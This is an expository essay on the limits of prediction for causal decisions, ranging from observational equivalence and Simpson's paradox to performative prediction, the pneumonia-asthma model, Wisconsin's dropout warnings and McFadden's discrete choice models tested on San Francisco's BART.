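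Researchers don't agree on what "spurious" means. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2023) defines a spurious correlation as one that a model learns and that fails under natural shifts in the data. That definition would exclude the eye colours. Veitch and colleagues use the word informally for a model's dependence on something an analyst thinks shouldn't matter, and say that this judgement has to be made for each problem.

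### Why more observations don't settle the matter

We can't always learn the causal graph from observed data, because different graphs can produce the same distribution. For example, suppose $X$ and $Y$ are both standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. The table gives three models that produce this, where each $\varepsilon$ is independent standard normal noise.

| Graph | Equations | Average $Y$ when we observe $X = 2$ | Average $Y$ when we set $X = 2$ |
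|---|---|---|---|
| $X \to Y$ | $Y = 0.8X + 0.6\varepsilon$ | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| $X \leftarrow Y$ | $X = 0.8Y + 0.6\varepsilon$ | 1.6 | 0 |
| $X \leftarrow Z \to Y$ | $X = \sqrt{0.8}\,Z + \sqrt{0.2}\,\varepsilon_1$, $\;Y = \sqrt{0.8}\,Z + \sqrt{0.2}\,\varepsilon_2$ | 1.6 | 0 |

A joint normal distribution depends only on the means, variances and correlations, and the three models share all of these. Every possible set of observations therefore has the same probability under each model, so more observations can't help us choose between them. Schölkopf and colleagues make the same point with the example that the number of storks predicts human birth rates in Europe. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might affect both, and observational data alone can't distinguish these explanations.

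With more variables the data can rule out some graphs. In the shed, for instance, the outdoor temperature says nothing further about the thermometer reading once we know the shed temperature. This would be false if the weather and the thermometer were separate causes of the shed temperature. But the whole chain can still run backwards. Let $X_2$ be normal with variance 3, and let

$$Y = \tfrac{2}{3}X_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}Y + \text{noise},$$

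with noise variances of 2/3 and 1/2. This gives exactly the same joint distribution as the original model. It also implies that setting the thermometer to 10 warms the shed by 6.7 degrees. We reject it because we know how thermometers work, and not because of anything in the measurements.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, the causal hierarchy theorem. They distinguish three layers of questions, called seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers the probabilities of what we observe, doing covers the results of interventions, and imagining covers questions in hindsight, such as whether a patient who died untreated would have lived with the drug. They prove that in almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one layer does not determine everything in the layer above. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being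 an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, because every model has a counterpart with the same observational probabilities but different results under some intervention.

The proof assumes a finite number of variables, each with finitely many possible values, and no feedback loops. It therefore doesn't cover the normal variables above, but the direct calculation does. One illustration shows that a lack of correlation is not evidence that a treatment has no effect. In the records, half of the patients get a treatment, and half of each group recovers. Perhaps the treatment does nothing. Or perhaps half of the patients recover with or without it, a quarter never recover, and the remaining quarter would recover only with the treatment but don't get it. Both possibilities produce the same records, but in the second, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 1/2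 to 3/4.

The theorem applies to data without causal assumptions, so Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general proof that causal inference is impossible. In the drug example, an analyst who knew the graph and had a record of each patient's resistance could calculate the 25% and the 40% from the hospital's records without an experiment. Assumptions can also help to find the graph. The standard assumption, faithfulness, is roughly that variables don't look independent merely because several influences happen to cancel out. It would rule out the second explanation of the recovery records, even though that explanation might be true. According to Bareinboim (2025), whether an effect can be computed depends on the question, the assumptions and the data together.

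The theorem still allows observations to narrow down an intervention's effect. In the drug example, 21.5% of all patients took the drug and survived, and 71% didn't take it. If everyone took it, survival would be between 21.5% and 92.5%, depending on how many of that 71% survived. By the same reasoning, survival would be between 22.7% and 51.7% if no one took it. So the records alone limit the drug's effect to between a loss of 30 percentage points and a gain of 70. That rules out half of the conceivable range, but the drug could still have no effect.

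Data from interventions can reduce the uncertainty much further, and sometimes a small amount is enough. Sreekumar and Boddeti trained neural networks on artificial data in which one label affected another, and mixed in cases where they had set the affected label independently of the other. On easy tasks, the networks learned the true boundary with only 1% interventional data, provided the training procedure kept observational and interventional data in separate batches. On tasks where the misleading feature was easier to learn than the right one, the networks relied less on the misleading feature as the share of interventional data grew.

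### Cartwright's argument

In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued that no set of correlations could take the place of causal knowledge. The paper begins with a letter to her from TIAA, a company that insures college teachers. TIAA wrote that its policyholders live longer on average than customers of commercial insurers, but that it wouldn't be true to tell her she would live longer if she bought a policy.

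Bertrand Russell had held that the only laws are laws of association, which state how often things occur together. Cartwright replies that such laws can't separate effective strategies from ineffective ones. Buying the policy goes with a long life just as giving up smoking does, yet only one of them is a way to live longer, and this is a fact about the world whatever anyone believes or wants. In her view a strategy $S$ is effective for a goal $G$ if

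$$\sum_j P(G \mid S, K_j)\,P(K_j) > \sum_j P(G \mid K_j)\,P(K_j),$$

where the $K_j$ are the possible combinations of all the *other* causes of $G$. The left-hand side is the formula for $\mathrm{do}(x)$ in the drug example, with resistance as the only other cause.

To show what happens without this correction, she uses the example of smoking and heart disease in a population where smokers tend to exercise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that among people who exercise, 10% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers get heart disease. Among people who don't exercise, the figures are 40% and 30%. If 80% of smokers exercise and only 20% of non-smokers do, then 16% of smokers get heart disease overall, compared with 25% of non-smokers. Smokers have a higher rate of heart disease within both groups but a lower rate overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

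Splitting the population by the wrong variable can create a reversal as easily as remove one, so it isn't safe to split by everything on record. When Berkeley's graduate school was accused of discriminating against women, its overall admission figures seemed to support the accusation. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell found that in most of the 85 departments women's chances were about the same as men's, and in some they were higher. Women had tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. Cartwright observes that nobody would have accepted the defence if the gap had disappeared only when applicants were sorted by how well they roller-skated. We treat the two cases differently because we believe that applying to a crowded department causes rejection and that skating doesn't, so the choice of what to hold fixed already depends on causal laws.

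Cartwright argues that many misleading correlations are stable over time and across random samples, so no statistical test would remove them. I think she is right, and the eye colours are a clear case. Her point answers the objection that an association with roller-skating must be an accident of finite data and would disappear in the true probabilities, which is correct only for coincidences. She also concludes that causal laws must be as objective as the strategies they support, but that is a metaphysical claim, and a planner can accept the rest of her argument without it.

 

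Her rules also complicate the Berkeley case, because she excludes from the $K_j$ any factor that the supposed cause brings about. Holding such a factor fixed would hide part of the effect. If being a woman influenced which department a person applied to, department is such a factor. Comparing applicants within departments would still show whether each department treated men and women alike, but not whether being a woman made admission to Berkeley less likely overall.

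## When is a forecast enough to decide by?

The insurer that wrote to Nancy Cartwright could use its policyholders' long lives to set its prices, because the reason they live long doesn't matter for pricing. But it couldn't truthfully promise her that buying a policy would lengthen her life. A correlation can be enough for choosing one action and useless for choosing another.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

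Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, separate the two kinds of decision with a short piece of calculus. Let $X_0$ be the thing a decision maker controls, $Y$ the outcome, and $\pi(X_0, Y)$ the payoff. A small change in $X_0$ affects the payoff directly. It may also change $Y$, and the change in $Y$ then affects the payoff too. By the chain rule, the total is

$$\frac{d\pi}{dX_0} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y)}_{\text{prediction}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}}_{\text{causation}}.$$

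The prediction term is the action's value if the outcome stays the same. It depends on $Y$, so the decision maker needs a forecast of $Y$. The causation term contains the action's effect on the outcome, which no forecast can provide.

Carrying an umbrella has no effect on the weather, so $\partial Y/\partial X_0 = 0$ and only the prediction term is left. If carrying it is a loss of 1 and getting soaked is a loss of 5, carrying it is better whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. The forecast can use anything correlated with rain, including other people's umbrellas. A farmer in a drought, however, benefits from a rain dance only if it brings rain, so the decision depends on the dance's causal effect. Any fee for the dance is the same in wet and dry weather, so it doesn't make a forecast necessary either.

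Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is replacing worn hips and knees. Recovery is painful and takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. They fitted a model to 65,395 patients of Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, and tested it on another 32,695. Between one and twelve months after surgery, 4.2% of patients died, but among the tenth with the highest predicted risk, 24% did. They then simulated giving the riskiest tenth's operations to eligible people of median risk who had not had one. Across Medicare, this would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year, more than three quarters of those passed over.

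They can call this a pure prediction problem only because others had already established the operation's effect. Doctors know that it improves life for those who survive, just as we know that umbrellas keep rain off. The analysis also assumes that surgery doesn't affect survival after the first month, and it leaves out deaths in the first month because complications may have caused them. It is weaker on the predicted risks of the substitute patients, which come from a model fitted to people whom surgeons had chosen to operate on. Surgeons may have passed over the substitute patients for reasons that don't appear in insurance claims.

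Many decisions are of this type, such as which restaurants to inspect. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024), co-written by two of the same economists, reports very high returns from algorithmic tools in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. By its calculations, the benefits in each field were a "free lunch", with no net cost to the public. Even so, the paper recommends more development and careful evaluation, not necessarily wider use straight away.

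### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s an American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe what happened. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler and older method. (The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5.)

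Another model in the project consisted of readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying. They did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked so well.

Suppose a hospital used the forecast to decide whom to admit. In this invented example, 8% of asthmatic patients die under intensive care, 25% would die if treated at home, and 11% of other patients die under ordinary hospital care. A perfectly accurate model gives asthmatic patients a risk of 8% and ranks them as safer than the rest. If the hospital sends its lowest-risk patients home, the asthmatic patients' death rate rises from 8% to 25%, because they lose the treatment that had made their risk low. This is again the gap between seeing and setting. Testing on held-out patients wouldn't reveal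 this problem, because doctors had sent the asthmatic ones among them to intensive care too.

The researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected for asthma, but they worried about the patterns they didn't know about. If doctors also treated pregnant women aggressively, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy is protective, and nobody could have found this by inspecting the network. So the researchers chose logistic regression and accepted its lower accuracy.

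Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate but still readable model to 14,199 patients from the project. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. An expert can use medical knowledge to delete such a term or reverse its sign, but this would probably lower the model's score on held-out patients, because asthma is associated with survival among them too.

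Intensive care may be only part of the explanation. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk on the case, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner. They would presumably still do so under a new admission rule, so part of their advantage might persist, but the records can't show how much.

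### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's education department has run a Dropout Early Warning System since 2012. Each year the system uses more than 40 facts about pupils and their schools to estimate every middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It labels each pupil as low, moderate or high risk and advises schools to help the high-risk pupils first. The state wants the warnings to help these pupils graduate, even though that would make its forecasts wrong.

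*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) covers about 215,000 pupils. The forecasts ranked them well by their risk of not graduating on time, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils.

Whether the labels helped anybody is a separate question. Comparing labelled with unlabelled pupils can't answer it, because the system picks out pupils who are likely to struggle. Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares pupils just on either side of a cutoff. A pupil gets the high-risk label if an upper estimate $u$ of her chance of graduating (usually the forecast plus 0.03) is below 0.785. Pupils at 0.784 and 0.786 are nearly alike, but only the former go to the front of the queue. Let $H$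 be 1 for pupils below the cutoff and 0 for the others. The analyst fits a line on each side,

$$Y = \alpha + \tau H + \gamma\,(u - 0.785) + \beta H\,(u - 0.785) + \text{error},$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the pupil graduated on time. The jump at the cutoff, $\tau$, is the estimated effect of the high-risk label.

With 1,888 pupils within 0.01 of the cutoff, the estimated gain in the graduation rate was 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). For the step from low to moderate risk, it was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). The label may therefore have had no effect, or it may have had a large one, since five points is about the gap between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. The estimate applies only to pupils near the cutoff, so it would miss any benefit to those far below it.

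Perdomo and colleagues suspect that schools lacked the guidance and money to help the pupils they were warned about. They also question whether the individual forecasts were needed. They trained one model on all the data and another only on data about schools and districts, then compared the 11% of pupils ranked at greatest risk by each. In the full model's group 61% graduated, and in the school-based model's group 68% did. If a programme raised every pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, except where that chance was already close to 100%, helping either group would produce the same number of extra graduates, and the more accurate model would have no advantage. That is a strong assumption, because the pupils in the school-based model's group had better attendance and higher test scores, and may have been easier to help. To choose well between the groups, the state would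 need to know how much help changes each pupil's chances, and predicted risk is only a proxy for that.

Trials elsewhere have had mixed results. Perdomo and colleagues cite a randomised trial of early-warning systems in 73 schools, which found slightly less chronic absence after a year and no effect on the other outcomes. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, which found that data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. That trial tested the advice and the forecasts together, so we can't tell what the forecasts would have achieved alone.

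### When people respond to the policy

In the hospital, doctors' decisions produced the misleading pattern. Economic policy adds a further difficulty because the people it affects change their behaviour in response. The economist Jacob Marschak used the example of a taxed monopolist in "Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction" (1953) to show that what a planner needs to know depends on which changes the past data already contain.

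Take a version with invented numbers. A firm that wants to sell $q$ units must charge a price of $20 - q$. Each unit costs it 4 to make, and the government takes a tax of $t$ per unit. The firm's profit is $(20 - q - 4 - t)\,q$. Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives

$$q = 8 - \tfrac{t}{2}.$$

If there has never been a tax and nobody plans one, the firm's past output of 8 is a good forecast and no theory is needed. If the tax has often changed, a regression of output on the tax recovers the equation above, and the government can use it without knowing anything about demand or costs. This regression is a reduced-form model, and it is enough for taxes like those already tried.

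The difficult case is a tax of 4 per unit where there has never been a tax, because the records don't show how the firm responds to one. An official who expects output to stay at 8 will budget for revenue of 32, but the firm will cut output to 6, so revenue will be 24. To predict this, the official needs the demand curve, the unit cost and the assumption that the firm maximises its profit.

Robert Lucas took the argument further in 1976, in "Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique". People act partly on what they expect, and what they expect depends on the policy in force. An equation fitted to their behaviour under one policy therefore has that policy built into its coefficients, and when the policy changes, so will the coefficients. One of his examples was the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In a simplified version, suppose that only unexpected inflation reduces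 unemployment:

$$\text{unemployment} = 5 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation}).$$

For years inflation has averaged 2%, with unpredictable ups and downs, so people expect 2%. The data follow the line $\text{unemployment} = 6 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{inflation}$, which also fits any held-out years from the same period. But if the government aims for 5% inflation and people come to expect it, inflation will no longer exceed their expectations on average, and unemployment will return to 5% instead of falling to the 3.5% that the line predicts.

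Economists were proposing theory as a remedy well before Lucas. In 1947 Tjalling Koopmans criticised colleagues who measured business cycles without any theory of what people were trying to do. In a passage quoted on the economics blog Uneasy Money, he complained that they studied the economy like the eruptions of "a mysterious volcano". He argued that, without theory, one can't draw policy conclusions from the regularities they found. After Lucas, many economists turned to structural models, which describe the preferences, technology and expectations behind behaviour. They hope that these stay the same when the policy changes, so that an analyst can estimate them under the old policy and calculate what people will do under the new one. Economists who model how bidders would adjust to new auction rules have the same hope.

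This has a drawback, because preferences and expectations are latent variables, and Steinhardt's objection applies to them. Suppose the monopolist always charges its unit cost, tax included, plus 8, instead of maximising profit. With no tax it charges 12 and sells 8 units, exactly as a profit-maximising firm would. With a tax of 4 it charges 16 and sells only 4 units, so the tax raises 16 instead of 24. The tax-free records fit both firms equally well. Knowing the demand curve and the costs exactly wouldn't help the official tell them apart, since they differ only in what they are trying to do. Past changes in the unit cost would help, because the profit-maximising firm passes on half of an increase to its customers and the other passes on all of it. Even then, the official has to assume that the firm treats a tax like any other cost.

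Some fitted equations can survive a change of policy, and Lucas's argument allows for this. People may not notice a small change, or the past data may include similar ones. An analyst also doesn't always need to know the whole structure. For example, if the price is $a - bq$ and the unit cost is $c$, the tax per unit that raises the most revenue from a profit-maximising monopolist is $t = (a - c)/2$, whatever the slope $b$, so a government that wanted only to find this tax wouldn't need to measure $b$. Marschak's general advice was to work out which combination of parameters a decision depends on and estimate only that.

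### When the forecast changes the outcome

Sometimes no policy has to change, because publishing a forecast is enough to alter what people do. In 2020 Juan Perdomo, later an author of the Wisconsin study, and three colleagues gave this a general mathematical treatment under the name performative prediction. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of the data that results when people use a model with parameters $\theta$. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

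$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z; \theta)\big],$$

where $z$ stands for a case's inputs and outcome. In the ordinary expected loss the distribution is fixed. Here $\theta$ appears twice, so changing the model changes both the forecasts and the cases it has to forecast.

This leads to two different ideas of a good model. A model is performatively *optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of all. It is performatively *stable* if it is the best model for the data it produces:

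$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\big[\ell(z; \theta)\big].$$

An analyst who refits a stable model to the latest data gets the same model back, so nothing in those data suggests a change.

A hypothetical website publishes the chance $\theta$ that a petrol station will run dry today, using the same figure for every station. Drivers who see a high figure rush to fill up, so the true chance becomes $0.3 + 0.5\,\theta$. The site first publishes 30%, the share of stations that ran dry before it opened, but drivers react and 45% run dry. The site refits its model and publishes 45%, and 52.5% run dry. With further refits, the figure rises towards 60%, where the forecast is exactly right and refitting no longer changes it.

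| Published chance | Stations that run dry | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 30% | 45% | 0.27 |
| 60% (stable) | 60% | 0.24 |
| 100% (optimal) | 80% | 0.20 |

A forecast of 100% is more accurate than the stable forecast, because publishing it causes so much panic that most stations run dry, and an outcome that happens 80% of the time is easier to predict than one that happens 60% of the time. The best forecast for drivers is the one with the largest error. "Optimal" here refers only to the accuracy of the forecasts, not to how people fare.

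Refitting converges in this example because each extra point in the forecast adds only half a point to the outcome. Perdomo and his colleagues prove more generally that repeated refitting leads to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function is suitably well behaved. They also show that a stable model and an optimal one can't be far apart when the response is weak. If the response is strong, refitting may never settle down.

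In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues, publishing the forecast is an action that affects $Y$, so what looked like an umbrella problem also has a causation term.

### Accurate models that harm patients

Hospitals often check whether a model is still accurate after they start using it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can pass this check even when using it causes patients to die.

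In a hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It uses a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding it from the patients who would benefit.

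Suppose, for example, that the two kinds of tumour are equally common, and that 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of patients with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive six months if treated and 30% if not. Before the change, when patients with fast-growing tumours are treated, the model's AUC is 0.60 and overall survival is 60%. Afterwards, when they are not treated, the AUC rises to 0.70 and overall survival falls to 50%. The AUC rises because using the model has lowered survival in the group that already had the worse prognosis, which makes survivors easier to distinguish from non-survivors by tumour type.

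A model can also help patients while its AUC falls. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 10% risk of a heart attack and half have a 30% risk, and that a model leads doctors to give the second group a drug that halves their risk. The average risk drops from 20% to 12.5%, but the AUC also drops, from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model that was preventing heart attacks.

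van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a substantial share of models can be harmful and keep or improve their AUC. They assume that the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, that the model adds one yes-or-no fact about each patient, and that the mix of patients stays the same. How well the model predicted the historical data plays no part in the conditions for harm. Their evidence is a proof and a set of simulations, so it establishes that such cases can arise without extreme treatment effects, and leaves open how often they arise in real hospitals. The practice behind the example is real, though. Doctors use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer partly to avoid aggressive treatment of patients with a poor outlook.

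Calibration is more revealing than the AUC in both numerical examples. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 50% chance of survival, about 50% survive. After the radiotherapy decision, only 30% of those patients survive, so the forecasts are too high. In the heart clinic, 15% of the patients with a forecast of 30% have a heart attack. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that was calibrated on the historical data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every kind of patient, the treatment hasn't changed or the change doesn't affect the outcome. A model that leads to better treatment must therefore lose its calibration.

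The Wisconsin system had both symptoms. Its scores underestimated pupils' chances of graduating, and its AUC of 0.80 was lower than an early estimate of 0.86. An effective programme would produce this pattern by helping pupils with low scores to graduate. A general rise in graduation rates, combined with an early estimate that was too optimistic, would also produce it. Because both explanations fit the changes in accuracy, Perdomo and colleagues needed the comparison at the cutoff to distinguish them. For medical models, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

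## Do choices that a model predicts well reveal people's preferences?

A structural model still predicts well after a policy change only if it represents people's preferences correctly. Analysts can't observe preferences directly, so they infer them from choices, usually with a discrete choice model, which covers decisions between separate options, such as driving to work or taking the bus.

### From choices to utilities

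The model gives each option $j$ a utility,

$$U_j = V_j + \varepsilon_j,$$

and assumes that a person takes the option with the highest total. $V_j$ is the part that depends on things the analyst has measured, such as cost and travel time. The noise $\varepsilon_j$ stands for everything else that sways the person. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone introduced this form in 1927 for people comparing physical stimuli, which they perceive with some error. In 1960 Jacob Marschak, the economist with the taxed monopolist, explored what it implied if the stimuli were levels of satisfaction.

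McFadden (2001), in *Decisiones económicas*, the Spanish version of his Nobel lecture, tells how it became a practical method. In 1965 Phoebe Cottingham, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked him to help her analyse how California's highway department chose routes for freeways. He proposed the formula

$$P_j = \frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}}$$

for the probability of choosing option $j$, now called the multinomial logit. $V_j$ was a weighted sum of a route's construction cost, its length, the parkland it would take and so on, with weights that reflected the officials' tastes. (Cottingham finished her thesis before his computer program worked.) He also showed that if the noise terms are independent and share one distribution, maximising utility leads to this formula only when that distribution has a particular shape, known as type I extreme value.

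With two options, the formula reduces to $\log(P_1/P_2) = V_1 - V_2$, so the log-odds of choosing the first option equal the utility gap. A 50% share means a gap of zero, and an 80% share means a gap of $\log 4$, or 1.39. Choices reveal only these gaps, since adding 10 to every utility changes nobody's decision. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling all the gaps along with the noise leaves every choice the same.

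Ratios of weights don't depend on the unit of utility, so they are easier to interpret than the weights themselves. Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, fitted a logit to 771 commuters around San Francisco. The weight on walking time was 2.43 times the weight on cost, with cost measured relative to each person's wage. If the model describes their preferences correctly, commuters would give up about two and a half hours' pay to avoid an hour of walking.

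### Cold drinks on warm days

Steinhardt's example of shoppers who want cold drinks in hot weather shows how inferring preferences from choices can go wrong. Suppose a shop sells one hot drink and one cold one. On warm days, which make up half the year, 80% of customers choose the cold drink, and on cool days 20% do. The utility gap in favour of the cold drink is therefore 1.39 on warm days and −1.39 on cool days.

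An analyst who has the sales but not the temperatures finds that customers chose the cold drink half the time. The gap that best fits her data is zero, so she concludes that customers are indifferent. Her forecast of 50% will be right for next year as a whole, even though customers clearly prefer one drink or the other each day.

Now suppose the shop hangs up a sign for its cold drinks on warm days only, and she adds the sign to her model. The best fit is

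$$V_{\text{cold}} - V_{\text{hot}} = -1.39 + 2.77 \times \text{sign},$$

where "sign" is 1 when the sign is up and 0 otherwise. This gives 80% on days with the sign and 20% on days without it, exactly the true probabilities on every day in the records. It will do equally well on held-out days. So the owner decides to hang the sign daily, and the model forecasts that 80% of customers will choose the cold drink. If the sign has no effect, the share over the year will be 50%.

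Temperature is a confounder here, but measuring it wouldn't be enough to fix the model. The sign and the warm weather always coincide, as the discounts and advertisements did earlier, so the shop would also have to hang the sign on a few cool days.

Steinhardt lists three ways a model can compensate for a missing variable like temperature, and expects a mix of them in practice. One is to assign the missing variable's effect to a variable correlated with it, as the model did with the sign.

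The model can also move the utilities closer together, which leaves more of each choice to the noise. The zero gap is an example, but the weights of variables unrelated to the weather can be distorted too. Suppose the shop discounts the cold drink on randomly chosen days, and the discount adds 1 to its utility. The drink's share then rises from 80% to 92% on warm days and from 20% to 40% on cool days. The average rises from 50% to 66%, which a model without temperature reproduces by giving the discount a weight of only 0.66. That model forecasts average sales correctly but understates customers' sensitivity to the discount by a third.

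The remaining way is to become less certain about the utilities. The analyst might let tastes differ between customers, with a gap of 1.39 for half of them and −1.39 for the rest. This model also fits the 50%, and with the correct weight of 1 it gets the average effect of the discount right. But it treats a difference between days as a difference between people, so it would still forecast 50% in a heatwave, when the actual figure would be 80%. The analyst could find the mistake by sorting the sales by day, but not from a survey that asked each customer once without recording the date.

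### A red bus beside the blue one

A logit can also fail when no variable is missing and the fit is perfect. In a standard example, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus, so the logit assigns the two options equal utility. The town then adds a red bus with the same route, timetable and fare. The red bus must have the same utility as the blue one, so the logit predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option. For that to happen, one commuter in six would have to stop driving because the town added a bus identical to the one already running. The sensible forecast is that half still drive and a quarter take each bus.

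The assumption responsible is independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the logit formula, the ratio of two options' probabilities is $e^{V_i - V_j}$, which doesn't depend on what else is available. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed this property as an axiom in 1959 because it would let experimenters work out choices among many options from choices between pairs.

The property comes from assuming that the noise in each option's utility is independent. Suppose a commuter likes the blue bus because she can read on it, and the analyst hasn't recorded this. She will like the red bus for the same reason, so the two buses should share their noise. If the model instead draws their noise independently, the red bus gets a separate chance of beating the car. The analyst can't detect this error in records from before the red bus was introduced, because they contain no pair of similar options.

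Refitting afterwards only hides it. If the analyst gives each option its own constant, the logit will match the shares of 50%, 25% and 25% exactly. But when the red bus raises its fare, the model implies that two thirds of the passengers it loses will switch to driving, although an identical bus is still running at the old fare. Chen (2025), in *Reinterpreting demand estimation*, gives the general rule. If $Y_j$ and $Y_k$ are the shares of options $j$ and $k$, the fraction of $k$'s lost customers who go to $j$ is

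$$\frac{Y_j}{1 - Y_k},$$

whatever the weights in the model. Here that is $0.5/0.75$ for the car. A simple logit therefore can't learn from data how people substitute one option for another, because the formula has fixed the answer in advance.

Several models relax the assumption. A nested logit puts similar options into groups and lets the noise within a group be correlated. For two identical buses that are each as attractive as the car, it gives the buses a combined share of

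$$\frac{2^{\lambda}}{1 + 2^{\lambda}},$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Independent noise means $\lambda = 1$ and a share of two thirds, and as $\lambda$ approaches 0 the share falls to one half. A mixed logit lets the weights vary from person to person, so that people who leave one bus tend to be people who like buses. A probit model uses normally distributed noise, which can be correlated between any options the analyst chooses.

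These models can give the right answer, but the old data may not be enough to find it. As long as the town has one bus, $\lambda$ has no effect on any recorded choice, so the analyst has to estimate it from other data, perhaps from a town that already has two competing bus lines.

### San Francisco's new railway

In the early 1970s McFadden looked for a hard test of his method and found one nearby. The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), an electric railway, was about to open around San Francisco. His team surveyed commuters in 1972, fitted a logit to how they got to work, and compared its predictions with what commuters did in 1975, once the trains were running. These are the results for 631 people:

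| Way of getting to work | Predicted share (standard error) | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% (11.4) | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 22.9% (10.7) | 21.7% |
| Bus | 14.9% (3.7) | 12.2% |
| BART | 6.3% (2.5) | 6.2% |

The official 1973 forecast was that BART would carry 15% of trips to work. It was loosely based on a gravity model, which predicts more travel between two districts when they are larger and the travel time between them is shorter. McFadden's model was much more accurate, and it also partly distinguished the people who would take the train from those who wouldn't. The 39 people who took it had an average predicted probability of doing so of 29%, compared with 5% for everyone else.

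McFadden admits he was lucky to come so close. With a standard error of 2.5 points, anything from about 1% to 11% would have been consistent with the model. He also lists some systematic errors, such as underestimating how many people would drive alone. In Access Magazine in 2002, he wrote that the team had been, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of buses.

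The error about walking was larger than this suggests. Train's validation test treated walking, taking a bus and driving to BART as three separate options. The model predicted that 7.5% of commuters would walk to BART, but 0.6% (four people) did. It predicted that 12.3% would use BART overall, but 6.8% did. Train then removed those four people from the sample and the walking option from the model. The predictions for everyone else match the figures in the Nobel lecture to one decimal place.

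So the 6.3% appears to be a forecast for commuters who didn't walk to the station, and nobody could have known to leave out the option of walking until the trains were running. A forecast made with the same model before the opening would have been closer to the official 15% than to the actual figure. The test was also easier than a real forecast because the model was given the travel conditions that commuters faced after the opening and didn't have to predict them.

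Train concluded that the logit's independence assumption, which causes the red bus problem, may have contributed to the overprediction but wasn't the main reason for it. The assumption was an obvious possible cause because five of the model's seven options were forms of public transport. But two models without it still overpredicted the use of public transport, by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the logit.

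A better explanation lies in the constants, which represent the average effect of an option's unmeasured features. Nobody had walked to BART before it opened, so Train used the constant for walking to a bus. When he refitted the model to data from after the opening, the constant for walking to BART was significantly lower. Some of the remaining error probably came from his walking times to bus stops, which were too short because he had taken them from a plan for 1980 that included many extra bus lines.

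The model's estimates of commuters' preferences held up better. Train tested whether commuters valued time spent walking, waiting or on board differently for BART and for buses, and found no significant differences. The sample included so few BART passengers that these tests could have missed large differences, but the result fits the view that the model had captured something real about how people weigh time and money, and that its errors came from factors it had no data on.

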